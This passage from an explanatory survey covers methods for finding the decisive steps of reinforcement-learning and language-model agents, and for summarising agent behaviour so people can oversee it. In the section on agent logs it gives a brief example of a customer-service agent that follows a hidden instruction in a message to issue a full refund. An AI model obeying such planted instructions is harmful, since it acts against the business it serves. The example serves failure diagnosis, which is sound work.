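- the board games Connect 4, Tic-Tac-Toe and Breakthrough
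- DouDizhu, a card game for three players.

Masking changed the mean return by 5.2% on average. The change was zero in CartPole but 15% in DouDizhu, where the network must have masked some steps that mattered.

To compare StateMask with other methods, Cheng and colleagues used a fidelity test. Each method ranked the steps of 500 recorded episodes. The researchers took the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the steps in an episode and found the longest unbroken sequence among them. They replayed the episode up to the start of this sequence, made the agent act at random until the end of it, and then let the agent finish. The fidelity score is

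log(change in reward / largest possible change) − log(length of sequence / length of episode)

so a method does well if randomising a short sequence has a large effect. If a tenth of an episode accounts for half of the largest possible change, the score is ln 5, or about 1.6. If it takes half of the episode to produce the same change, the score is zero.

StateMask had the highest fidelity in all ten environments, beating two scores based on the agent's value estimates as well as EDGE, a 2021 method that trains a model to predict an episode's total reward and analyses which steps influenced the prediction. Its advantage over EDGE was especially large in StarCraft II and DouDizhu. Cheng and colleagues explain that EDGE's model performs poorly on long episodes, and that value estimates tend to be similar for neighbouring states, which makes it hard to single out one step.

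The test favours StateMask, because it measures the effect of random actions, which is what StateMask was trained on. In a separate survey, 41 people watched videos of Kick-And-Defend with the critical steps highlighted. For a nearly optimal agent, 71% said StateMask's choices matched their intuition best, and for a weaker agent, 59% did. The survey didn't test whether the highlights helped anyone predict what the agent would do.

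Some of the steps StateMask selected suggest that it can find early strategic decisions, which Q-value gaps tend to miss. In one StarCraft II game, it selected the first few steps, when the agent was constructing the buildings it needed for its army. The final attack ranked low because the enemy had already lost its army and the agent's units would attack automatically. In a game of Connect 4, it selected the first move and the last two.

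One weakness is that the effects of masking different steps can cancel out. Suppose acting at random would lose 5 points at one step and gain 5 at another, where the agent makes a mistake. Masking both leaves the return unchanged, so both steps can appear unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), by most of the same researchers, simplifies the training. It assumes that a random action is never better on average than following the agent's policy. Masking then can't raise the return, so training only needs to maximise the masked agent's return plus a small bonus for each masked step. This cut training time by an average of 16.8% with similar fidelity. However, the assumption is doubtful for weak agents. In the earlier StateMask experiments, simply maximising the masked agent's return gave less accurate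 results for poorly trained agents.

*RICE* uses the critical states as extra starting points for further training. In a driving simulator, this raised an agent's score from 10.3 to 17.0, while random extra starting points raised it to 11.7. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, the choice of starting points made almost no difference. Cheng and colleagues note that an agent may already take the best action in a critical state, in which case practising there achieves little. Supervising the agent there would also achieve little, because a high importance score means that a mistake would have serious consequences, not that the agent is likely to make one.

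### Simulators and realistic mistakes

These methods normally need a simulator, because random actions can be dangerous in the real world, such as when a delivery robot is crossing a road. Grushin and colleagues' sampling procedure for measuring true criticality also needs a way to return to a given state. The simulator can either save and restore the state or, if the same actions always lead to the same result, replay the episode from the start.

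Many agents learn in a simulator anyway, but a simulator that is good enough for training may still give misleading importance scores. If its drivers always brake for the robot, every crossing will look harmless. Grushin and colleagues list the accuracy of safety margins outside the simulator as a question for future research.

Random actions also differ from the mistakes that agents and people make. A robot with a faulty camera might drift left for 20 steps. Twenty random steering commands would turn it left about as often as right, so the robot would stay near its path and the state would seem safe. One disastrous action among many also barely affects the result, just as it barely affects the gap to the average Q-value.

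Grushin and colleagues decided against replacing the agent's choice with the action it rates worst, because that action may not be bad at all, and an important state would then get a low score. When the likely faults are known, it makes more sense to simulate them directly, for example by repeating the previous action, delaying the response by a second or copying errors from failed runs. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

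### Finding important states from video

Sometimes only recordings are available, with no simulator or access to the agent. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) presents the Deep State Identifier, which needs only video of each episode and its return. One network learns to predict the return from the video. Another gives every frame a weight between 0 and 1, and is trained so that the weighted frames still allow a good prediction of the return, the weights are low overall, and the frames left out are useless for predicting the return.

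Liu and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They labelled a state as critical if it came just before an action such as picking up the key or opening a door. The method's F1 score, which penalises both missed states and false alarms, was 80.3% against these labels. With only the first of the three training aims, the score was 69.0%.

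The method finds frames that predict the outcome, but the agent's choice may not matter in those frames. For example, a frame of a robot lying on its back strongly predicts failure, but by then the robot's actions may no longer change the outcome. The method also needs many recordings, with 2,000 episodes in the training set for the grid world and 21,500 for Pong.

### Several agents at once

The operator of a team of agents needs to know which agent matters most at a given moment. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends masking to teams. Its method, EMAI, gives each agent its own masking policy but trains the policies together, because the effect of one agent's random action may depend on what its teammates do. As in StateMask, training aims to mask as much as possible while keeping the team's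 reward unchanged.

They tested EMAI on seven tasks involving StarCraft battles, simulated football and navigation. At every step, they randomised the actions of the agent that EMAI ranked as most important, and compared the effect on reward with that of randomising an agent picked at random. In a battle of 27 soldiers against 30, the effect was 1.6 times as large. Applying StateMask to each soldier separately gave a ratio of only 0.74, so picking soldiers at random would have been better. EMAI's advantage over StateMask was much smaller in one of the football tasks, where the ratios were 1.22 and 1.10.

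EMAI sometimes selected agents that an observer might overlook. In the battle, it selected soldiers at the two ends of the line, who were spreading out to surround the enemy. In football, it selected a player running to where a pass would land. No one has tested whether this information would help an operator supervise a team better.

### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Researchers test a language model's sentence by having the model write it again and seeing whether the outcome changes, because replacing it with random text would nearly always produce nonsense. The comparison is therefore only with what the model was likely to write, as in Shen and colleagues' test of search agents.

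In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this to the reasoning a model writes before answering a maths problem. For each of ten difficult problems, they generated one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, they let the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, and compared the final answers.

The new sentence often means the same as the old one, which reveals nothing about the old one's importance. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only those continuations whose new sentence has a sufficiently different meaning. The importance of a sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

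importance = Σ p(answer) ln [p(answer) / q(answer)]

Here p is the share of each answer when a different sentence replaces the original, and q is the share when the original stays. The score is zero if the shares are the same. If 80% of the continuations are correct with the original sentence and 30% with a replacement, and all the wrong answers are identical, the score is 0.58.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits. The correct answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. When the model starts to convert the number to decimal in sentence 13, the share of correct continuations rises sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, does not detect the importance of this sentence because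 the conversion has not yet produced a result.

Across the 20 solutions, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations and recalled facts, but the interruption method ranked calculations highest. A calculation may change the answer the model would give at that moment, but it may be almost inevitable once the model has chosen a plan. Anyone checking a long chain of reasoning should therefore probably start with the choice of plan.

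The study covers only ten problems, chosen because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time, and most of its analysis concerns one small model. A low score also doesn't mean that a sentence is correct. The model may correct a mistake later, or several independent lines of reasoning may lead to the same answer.

### Finding the decisive step in an agent's log

When an agent built on a language model fails, an earlier step often causes the harmful action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful action, but the decision one step earlier caused it.

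Shah's method goes back to one step, lets the agent choose again, runs everything that follows and repeats this many times. When the agent chooses again at an early step, it also chooses again at every later one. Suppose that the refund still goes out in 45% of the runs resampled from the lookup, 45% of those resampled from the decision, and 100% of those resampled from the step that issues it. The lookup seems as important as the decision only because the agent also makes the decision again in those runs. Shah therefore selects the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. In this example, that step is the decision.

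Testing one step at a time gives misleading results when two errors cause a failure together. If an agent misreads an amount and then skips a check, correcting either error would prevent the failure, so each appears to be fully responsible. The *Shapley value* divides the responsibility between them. Computing it involves holding the original steps in place one after another, in many different orders, and averaging how much each step adds to the probability of failure. In an artificial three-step example with two joint causes, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, compared with correct values of 0.455, 0.455 and 0.

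Shah tested the method on artificial cases like this one, where the right answer was known, using imitation tools that always gave the same results. The method doesn't cover real tools with side effects. A second run could issue another refund or send another email, so a company would need to run the agent in a safe copy of its systems. Coding agents are easier to rerun because their files can be restored. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) restores a coding agent's earlier state, makes it take a different action and compares the results.

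Asking another language model to read the log takes far less compute than rerunning the agent. Shah cites the Who&When benchmark, on which the best such method identified the decisive step only about 14% of the time. *DeFA* (2026) first draws a graph of how errors spread from step to step. The model then judges whether a correct alternative was available at each suspicious step, and whether taking it would have made the run succeed. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, compares two rankings wrongly at step 16 and reports the resulting count at step 19. *DeFA* correctly identifies step 16 as the decisive error. This result is still a prediction about what would have happened, which a rerun could confirm.

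Other methods look for a change that turns failure into success. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns all the later steps, and searches for the smallest repair that works. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) uses such steps as training examples. A successful repair gives a developer something specific to fix, but one success may be luck. If an agent would succeed in 30% of reruns with its original action, a single success after a replacement is weak evidence, so the original action needs rerunning too.

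With 100 reruns per step, a 50-step log requires 5,000 partial runs. One way to save money is to read the log first and rerun only the suspicious steps. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reruns a random selection of decisions and corrects statistically for the rest. This gives a good estimate of an average effect, which is useful in training, but a person investigating one failure still needs enough reruns of the steps in that log.

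### Finding the step where help works

A supervisor also needs to know where stepping in would improve the result, which may not be where the agent went wrong. To measure this, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, took 1,864 runs by two language-model agents that used simulated apps, did household tasks in a text world or shopped online. At every step except the last, they separately tried giving the agent four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect on its goal, feedback from a critic, the next action from a stronger model, and advice based on earlier failures. They let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 new runs.

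They then checked whether uncertainty scores that take little compute, calculated from the model's word probabilities, could have predicted the results. In the tasks with simulated apps, a combination of 14 scores was moderately good at recognising runs that would fail. It ranked a failed run above a successful one up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But no single score was good at finding the step where help would be most useful. When the help was advice based on earlier failures, the best score's ranking of the steps typically had a correlation of only 0.15 with the measured benefit.

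The best step for stepping in also varied across the four kinds of help, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.19. A step where a stronger model can rescue the run may be a poor place for a reminder to reflect. In runs that would have succeeded without help, stepping in at a random point reduced the success rate by up to 14 percentage points for one agent and 32 for the other.

Li and colleagues used the measured results to train a monitor, much as Grushin and colleagues calibrated their low-compute score. The monitor uses all the uncertainty scores to estimate the benefit of helping at each step, and intervenes only when the estimate is high enough to keep interference with successful runs below a set limit. The monitor improved the agents' results in all 12 test settings, by 7.8 percentage points on average. The gains ranged from about 1 point for one agent in the simulated apps to 26 points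 for the same agent in the household tasks.

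## Choose which states to show

Summarizing a recording by showing the ten states with the highest importance scores usually works badly because those states repeat one another. Suppose a delivery robot records its state ten times a second and spends one difficult minute at a crossing blocked by a lorry. That minute contains 600 nearly identical states, all with high scores, and they could fill the whole summary, leaving out any states with cyclists, kerbs or flooded paths.

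A single state also lacks context. A still image of a robot halfway across a road doesn't show whether the light was green when the robot set off, or whether it reached the other side. A ranking by importance doesn't show how common each situation is. Ten near-collisions look the same whether they happened in one afternoon or over a year.

*Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot. A summary based only on importance might show the robot escaping from one collapsing structure after another. A better summary would also show it finding its way in poor visibility, meeting a fire and searching for victims in several places. The paper recommends considering how well the summary covers the range of situations and how likely each situation is, while keeping the summary short enough for people to watch.

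### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

HIGHLIGHTS provides context by showing short video clips instead of single states. It runs the agent in a simulator and keeps a fixed number of clips, each built around one important state. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each, chosen from 50 simulated games. The program works as follows:

1. Let the agent take a step, and keep a running record of the latest 40 states and actions.
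2. Calculate the importance of the new state, which is the highest Q-value minus the lowest.
3. Select the state if the summary has fewer than five clips, or if the state is more important than the least important one in the summary. In the second case, delete the clip of that least important state.
4. After ten more states, save the running record as the new clip. It contains 29 states before the important one, the important state itself and the ten that followed.
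5. Consider no other state until 50 steps after the selected one, so that clips don't overlap.

The program doesn't have to store 50 whole games, and it can run while the agent is still training. But the minimum gap can make it miss the most important moment. Suppose the lowest score in the summary is 12. A ghost comes into view, and the program selects that state, which scores 13. Fifteen steps later the ghost is beside Pacman and the score is 30, but the program is still skipping new states and the clip has already ended. With enough memory, it is safer to score the whole recording first and then pick the highest peaks at least 50 steps apart.

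Clip length should depend on how long an action takes to show its effect. If a robot records ten states a second, the ten states after the important one cover only one second, which is too short to show whether the robot crossed the road safely.

Video suits agents that move. For an agent that gives investment advice, Amir and colleagues suggest text or charts that show each situation and the action taken. For a coding agent, a clip could be the log entries before and after an important command.

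### Replacing the most similar clip

HIGHLIGHTS can still fill a summary with similar clips, because it always deletes the least important clip. Amir and Amir therefore made a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary. If the new state is more important, its clip replaces the similar state's clip. Otherwise the summary stays as it is.

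Suppose a summary has room for three clips. Two show Pacman escaping from a ghost, with importance scores of 20 and 18, and one shows it eating a power pellet, with a score of 9. Pacman then escapes from another ghost, in a state that scores 15. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pellet clip with the new escape, leaving three escapes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with one of the earlier escapes and, because the new one scores lower, keeps the power pellet clip.

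This requires a measure of similarity. If a list of numbers describes each state, the program can use the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The numbers need similar ranges. If one is the distance to a pedestrian, from 0 to 100 metres, and another is 0 for a red light and 1 for a green one, the colour of the light will hardly affect the result.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces repetition but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, the summary still has two ghost escapes. Even a completely new kind of situation has to score higher than the most similar clip in the summary, though the two may have little in common.

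### The Pacman experiments

Amir and Amir tested whether the summaries help people choose the better of two agents. They trained three Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and these scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

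In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries made with HIGHLIGHTS, summaries made from the first five clips of the agent's play, and summaries made from five random clips. The odds of choosing the better agent (the number of correct choices for each wrong one) were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. For example, if 60% of choices were correct with random clips, which is odds of 1.5, then 78% would be correct with HIGHLIGHTS, which is odds of 3.57.

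Clips from the start of the game were easy to beat. They misled people most when comparing the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early in the game and looked reckless. Random clips were harder to beat, and HIGHLIGHTS did significantly better than them only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. The two weaker agents played too similarly to tell apart easily, while the best and worst were so different that random clips were enough.

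The second experiment, with 48 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips. Overall, compared with random clips, the odds of a correct choice were 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS. For the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, the odds were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. The two methods did not differ significantly for the other pairs.

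A single clip may explain much of the advantage on the hardest pair. Participants often explained their choice by saying that a ghost had caught the weaker agent, which the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary happened to show. Amir and Amir warn that people may give too much weight to one event if the summary doesn't show how likely it is.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, people comparing the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games were right significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS again led to better choices than random clips, with no difference found in confidence. Amir and Amir suggest that people can't tell what a short summary has left out. Asking viewers whether they feel they understand the agent is therefore not a good way to test a summary.

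### Common situations and rare ones

Neither version of HIGHLIGHTS accounts for how often a situation occurs. Randomly chosen clips do reflect this, because a situation that fills half of the recording will fill about half of the clips, but they will usually leave out rare dangers.

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared 11 ways of choosing clips of three agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. The first agent played well. The second could see cars from so far away that it was overcautious and often ran out of moves on the road. The third had received such a large penalty for falling into the river during training that it never got across. The 82 participants watched short clips of all three and said where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was.

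The study measured how far people's answers were from the truth, with 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the largest possible difference. For the overcautious agent, answers about where it spent its time scored 0.77 when people saw only rare situations, 0.70 when they saw only highly favourable ones, and 0.30 when they saw two common and two rare ones. Clips in which the agent was uncertain what to do worked best for this agent, at 0.04, but they scored 0.37 for the agent that played well, compared with 0.03 for common situations alone.

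No method worked for every agent and every question. Showing only an agent's failures made all the agents look equally bad, and showing one clip of each of the six types also led to poor answers and the lowest confidence. Half of those six clips showed rare or uncertain moments, which may have made the agents look worse than they were. None of the methods revealed what was wrong with the agent that feared water. Participants thought it needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs in the river.

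A good summary of a robot's behavior would therefore include some ordinary crossings as well as the dangerous ones. A caption could show how often each situation occurs, such as "3 of 2,000 crossings". The Frogger study also recommends giving figures for the agent's overall performance, so that people don't have to guess it from a few clips.

Selection methods can only show situations that occurred in the recording. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) deals with agents that will work in conditions different from their training. It argues that the ten lowest-entropy states from training would do little to help people predict how the agent will perform in the new conditions, and proposes showing them what the agent does from a more diverse set of states. For example, a robot trained in dry weather should also be recorded in simulated rain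 before anyone chooses the clips.

Summaries of whole teams have had less testing. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people rated a new kind of team summary as slightly more complete than a simpler one, but their other ratings did not differ significantly.

### One state from each cluster

Huang and colleagues avoided repetition by grouping similar states before choosing which to show. They recorded 10,000 steps for each driving policy and kept the 1,000 states with the highest importance scores. They then sorted these into ten clusters with k-means++, a standard method. It starts from ten well-separated centres, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps. The summary shows the most important state from each cluster.

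They measured similarity using the output of the last hidden layer of the policy's neural network, the numbers from which the network calculates its action. Nobody has to design a list of features, but the clusters depend on what the network has learned to distinguish. If it doesn't distinguish a cyclist from a road sign, both may end up in the same cluster, and the summary may show only the sign.

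Each cluster gets one place in the summary, whether it contains three states or 600. This gives rare dangers a chance to appear, but again hides how often they occur. Stating each cluster's size would help only partly, because the clusters cover just the top 10% of states, and the full recording gives a better count.

Clustering requires storing and comparing all the states, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV can select states as the agent runs. However, the states HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selects depend on the order in which situations occur, a problem clustering doesn't have.

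### When a viewer should take over

Huang and colleagues' rule for taking control also lets a viewer check an agent before using it, by comparing the situations she considers important with those that the agent's own scores mark as important.

| Viewer considers it important | Agent's scores mark it as important | Before using the agent | While the agent is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing to check | Leave it alone |
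| No | Yes | A false alarm, which may mean the agent has misunderstood the task | Leave it alone |
| Yes | Yes | Check the action, and reject the agent if it is wrong | Leave it alone if the action was right |
| Yes | No | A missed danger, which is a reason to reject the agent | Take control |

In the last row, the agent might still do the right thing. But the viewer has no evidence that it will, and the agent's scores suggest it hasn't learned how much the choice matters, so taking control is the cautious decision.

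She sees only ten states, so it is hard for her to work out which others the agent would score as important. A state showing a pedestrian stepping into the road might be missing because the agent gave it a low score, because another state represents the same cluster, or because it fell just outside the top 10%. Only the first reason is a sign of danger. The 10% limit is also arbitrary, since it always selects 1,000 of 10,000 states, however many are important.

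Letting the viewer ask about particular situations is more reliable. If she lists the dangers she cares about, a program can look up the score and the chosen action for each one, so she doesn't have to notice that the summary left one out. Amir and colleagues recommend an interface that starts with an automatic summary and then lets users describe a situation and ask what the agent would do in it.

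### Which errors viewers noticed

In their Pong study, Huang and colleagues tested whether people notice different kinds of error in a summary. They made up five sets of important states, each with at most one error. One set was correct, one left out an important state, two included a state that was not really important (a borderline case in one of them), and one showed a wrong action. Each of the 72 participants either saw one of these sets or read only that the policy won 95% of the time. They then decided whether to take control in six situations, two of which were truly important.

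People reacted most strongly to the wrong action. Those who saw it trusted the policy less than people who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each difference). Leaving out an important state or presenting an unimportant one as important did not significantly worsen any of these ratings. Participants who saw either of these two errors tended to take control more often in the two important situations, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

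This is a problem for the takeover argument, which relies on viewers noticing missing states. Huang and colleagues suggest that people assumed the policy could handle situations they hadn't seen because Pong is so simple. Whatever the reason, we can't expect viewers to notice without help that a dangerous state is missing.

In the driving study, which used real policies, only participants who saw important states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. Some of the states selected for the worse policy were visibly odd because the situation was not important at all, and on average its selected states showed simpler traffic. Each participant also judged both policies, which may have made these weaknesses easier to spot than in Pong, where each person saw only one set of states.

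Participants' stated trust did not differ significantly between the policies, but they agreed significantly more with the better policy's choice of important states (p = 0.01). Their decisions about taking control were therefore more informative than their answers about trust.

Participants who saw the important states were also less likely than the others to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this increase in trust as a benefit, but the worse policy was known to fail in two of the seven important situations in the test. The summary helped people tell the policies apart, but it may still have left them relying too much on the worse one.

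The study does not settle what to do about an agent that performs well but whose important states make no sense. Huang and colleagues suspect that such an agent should not be trusted, because it will probably fail in situations unlike those it was trained on.

### Choosing examples that let people predict the rest

A summary can also be designed for policy reconstruction, which means helping people work out the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations they haven't seen. The most important states may not be the best examples for this. Any competent driver brakes for a pedestrian, so a clip of a car doing so shows little about how that car differs from others.

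To choose the examples, a designer needs a model of how viewers generalise. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, express the aim as

maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π) with |T| = k

Here T is a set of k examples, each consisting of a state and the agent's action. M is the model of the viewer, π̂ is the policy that this model would infer from the examples, π is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

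One possible model is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) use the example of a delivery robot that loses 1 point for every move and 3 for crossing mud. The viewer knows the penalty for moving but not the penalty for crossing mud.

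In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra moves to avoid a patch of mud. If m is the penalty for crossing mud, measured in moves, a viewer can infer that m ≥ 2, because otherwise the robot would have gone straight through. In the second, avoiding the mud would take four extra moves, and the robot crosses it instead, so the viewer can infer that m ≤ 4. These two examples narrow m to between 2 and 4, while a hundred clips of the robot with no mud nearby would not narrow it at all.

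With several unknown rewards, each comparison between what the robot did and what it could have done gives an inequality of the same kind:

w · (μ_chosen − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

The vector w contains the reward for each feature, such as a move or a patch of mud, and μ counts how often each feature occurs along a path, with later occurrences usually counting for less. A program can look for a small set of demonstrations whose inequalities rule out as many wrong values of w as possible.

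People don't reason this exactly. They can't always tell the best path from one that is nearly as good, so a demonstration that would let a computer identify the agent's rewards may leave them unsure. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tried several models of an imperfect viewer watching a self-driving car. In some, the viewer rejects a possible set of rewards only if it would have led to clearly different driving. In others, she gradually considers it less likely instead of rejecting it.

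Examples chosen with one of these models helped people predict the car's behaviour significantly better than examples chosen for a perfect reasoner. The other models gave about the same results as assuming a perfect reasoner, so allowing for human error helps only if the model matches the errors people make. People predicted best when the examples also covered every driving strategy. If a car sometimes cuts in front of others, people also need to see a case in which it brakes and merges behind. Coverage therefore matters for reconstruction as well as for summaries based on importance.

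### How people generalise from examples

Viewers may use *imitation* rather than think about rewards. Imitation means finding the most similar example and expecting the same action. A person who has seen a robot stop at two red lights can expect it to stop at a third without knowing what it is trying to achieve.

Lage and colleagues first tested how much this difference matters by using computer programs as viewers. One task was a grid world in which colours determined the rewards. When the summary was designed for inferring rewards, a program that inferred rewards predicted 91% of the agent's other actions correctly, but a program that imitated examples got only 24% right. When the summary was designed for imitation, the imitating program got 63% right and the reward-inferring program 20%. In a shorter paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), the same researchers found that the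 mismatch is not always so harmful, because some summaries of Pacman and a simulation of HIV treatment worked reasonably well for both kinds of program.

They then asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in the grid world or the HIV simulation. In the HIV task, the agent used six measurements to choose drugs, and the researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements. Lage and colleagues classified 78% of participants as imitating, based on how they described their reasoning, and found only one who inferred rewards. People who saw the summary designed for imitation predicted 45% of the actions correctly, compared with 33% for the other summary and 25% for guessing.

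The match with people's reasoning may be only part of the reason for that difference. The imitation summary showed 12 separate states, while the other showed four sequences of three states. Separate states may have covered more kinds of patient.

In the grid world, 27% of participants (20 people) described inferring rewards and 15% (11 people) described imitation, while the other descriptions were too vague to classify. Accuracy was about the same for both types of summary, at 38% and 37%. But participants who described inferring rewards got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. These groups were small, and people who reason better may also be better at describing how they reason.

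Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, found a similar pattern in two other grid worlds. Of the 25 participants who had to explain their predictions, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, and these 15 generally predicted the robot's path better than the others. Only two mostly imitated earlier examples.

People seem to reason naturally about rewards when the goal and the costs are easy to see, as in a small grid. In an unfamiliar task with many measurements, they probably rely on similarity instead. Before building a summary for reconstruction, it is worth showing a few examples to some intended users and asking them to predict the next action and explain how they decided. If their explanations vary, a summary that works for both ways of reasoning is safer than one optimized for either.

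### Testing viewers along the way

A fixed set of examples can't adjust when a viewer misunderstands one, so Lee and colleagues ask the viewer to predict the robot's path after each lesson. If the answer is wrong, the program shows the right path, gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake and tests the viewer again. The program keeps an estimate of what the viewer believes about the rewards and updates it after every demonstration and answer.

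A study with 206 participants compared this method with two simpler ones. One group saw only preselected demonstrations. Another also took tests and saw the right answers, but didn't get the full method's extra demonstrations. The median total of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups. The study measured *regret*, the reward lost by following the participant's predicted path instead of the best one. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone and 0.24 with the full method, which is 43% lower. The group that took tests but got no extra demonstrations averaged 0.29, which was not significantly different from either.

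Most of the benefit came from the harder of two tasks, in which a robot had to decide whether fetching a skateboard was worth the detour. On that task, people who took tests but got no extra demonstrations found the teaching less usable than people who took no tests did, and some asked for more demonstrations. When a test reveals a mistake, the learner should therefore see another demonstration.

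As in the Pacman experiments, people's own impressions did not show which method worked better. All three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot, even though the full method led to better predictions.

Narayan tried to improve the tests by showing people a wrong path and asking them to explain and correct it, a technique that has helped pupils learn mathematics. This did not significantly improve their predictions, either immediately or a day later, but the study had only 39 participants, 30 of whom returned for the second test.

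## Add comparisons, reasons and text to a summary

A clip of a robot stopping at a kerb doesn't show why it stopped. The robot may have detected a cyclist, it may be saving its battery, or it may stop at every kerb. To help explain an agent's behaviour, researchers have tried adding four things to summaries: a comparison with another agent or action, marks on the image, a breakdown of the expected reward, and a written description.

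### Where two agents disagree

For someone choosing between two robots, watching a separate summary of each is often a poor way to compare them. Amitai and Amir (2022) point out in *I Don't Think So* that two good agents will probably treat the same states as important and take the same action in them. Their HIGHLIGHTS summaries may then look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell what one agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

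Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for states in which the two agents choose different actions:

1. Run agent A in a simulator and check, in every state, which action agent B would take.
2. When the actions differ, save the state and let B take over for a few steps (five in the game Frogger, ten in a highway simulator).
3. Restore the saved state and let A continue.
4. Repeat everything with the roles swapped, because the agent in control determines which situations come up.
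5. Rank the disagreements and show the top five for each role, with both agents on the screen at once.

Many disagreements are harmless. One car may overtake on the left and the other on the right, and a few seconds later both are in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore rank a disagreement by where it leads:

importance = |V(s_A) − V(s_B)|

Here s_A and s_B are the last states the two agents reach, and V is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value. The program first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1 so they can be compared. Suppose the agents rate A's last state at 0.9 and 0.8, and B's at 0.3 and 0.5. The sums are 1.7 and 0.8, so the importance is 0.9.

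The formula works well when both agents would agree that one of them ended up better off. But if each prefers its own result, for example rating it 0.9 and the other agent's 0.3, the importance is zero. A buyer choosing between a fast car and a cautious one would want to see such disagreements, but the ranking could leave them out.

In the first of two experiments, 74 people compared three Frogger agents, two at a time, and tried to pick the better player. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, and the other two averaged 55,000 and 50,000. For every pair, people who saw disagreement summaries chose correctly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The evidence was strong for the two pairs that included the best agent (p < 0.001) and weaker for the other pair (p = 0.018). Some people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries described the best agent as indecisive, apparently because one clip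 showed its frog leaping between logs as if it had no plan.

The second experiment used cars trained to value different things, such as speed or distance from other vehicles. Each of the 45 participants saw both kinds of summary and judged which car showed more of a given trait. Disagreement summaries did significantly better for only one pair of cars, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of a car that had learned to keep its distance happened to show it only in the right-hand lane, which the other car preferred. The type of summary didn't significantly affect people's confidence or satisfaction in either experiment.

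The method is therefore best suited to finding the more capable of two agents or checking what changed between two versions of the same agent. It needs both agents' Q-values and a simulator that can return to a saved state.

### What a different action would have led to

The same idea works with a single agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, which makes the agent take its second-best action in a state, returns control to its policy, and records the next few states. The viewer sees the agent's car and a red rectangle that moves away from it, showing where the car would have gone after the second-best action.

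If the alternative path is too short, the two paths hardly separate, and if it is too long, later events influence the outcome more than the choice does. Amitai and colleagues used seven steps on the highway. Computing an alternative for every state of an 80-step run takes 560 extra steps, but the program has to do this only once, before anyone watches. To build a summary, the program ranks states by the difference in value between the ends of the two paths and shows the top four.

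Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action because it is the agent's most likely alternative. They mention letting an operator choose the alternative instead, which might answer her question better, but they did not test this.

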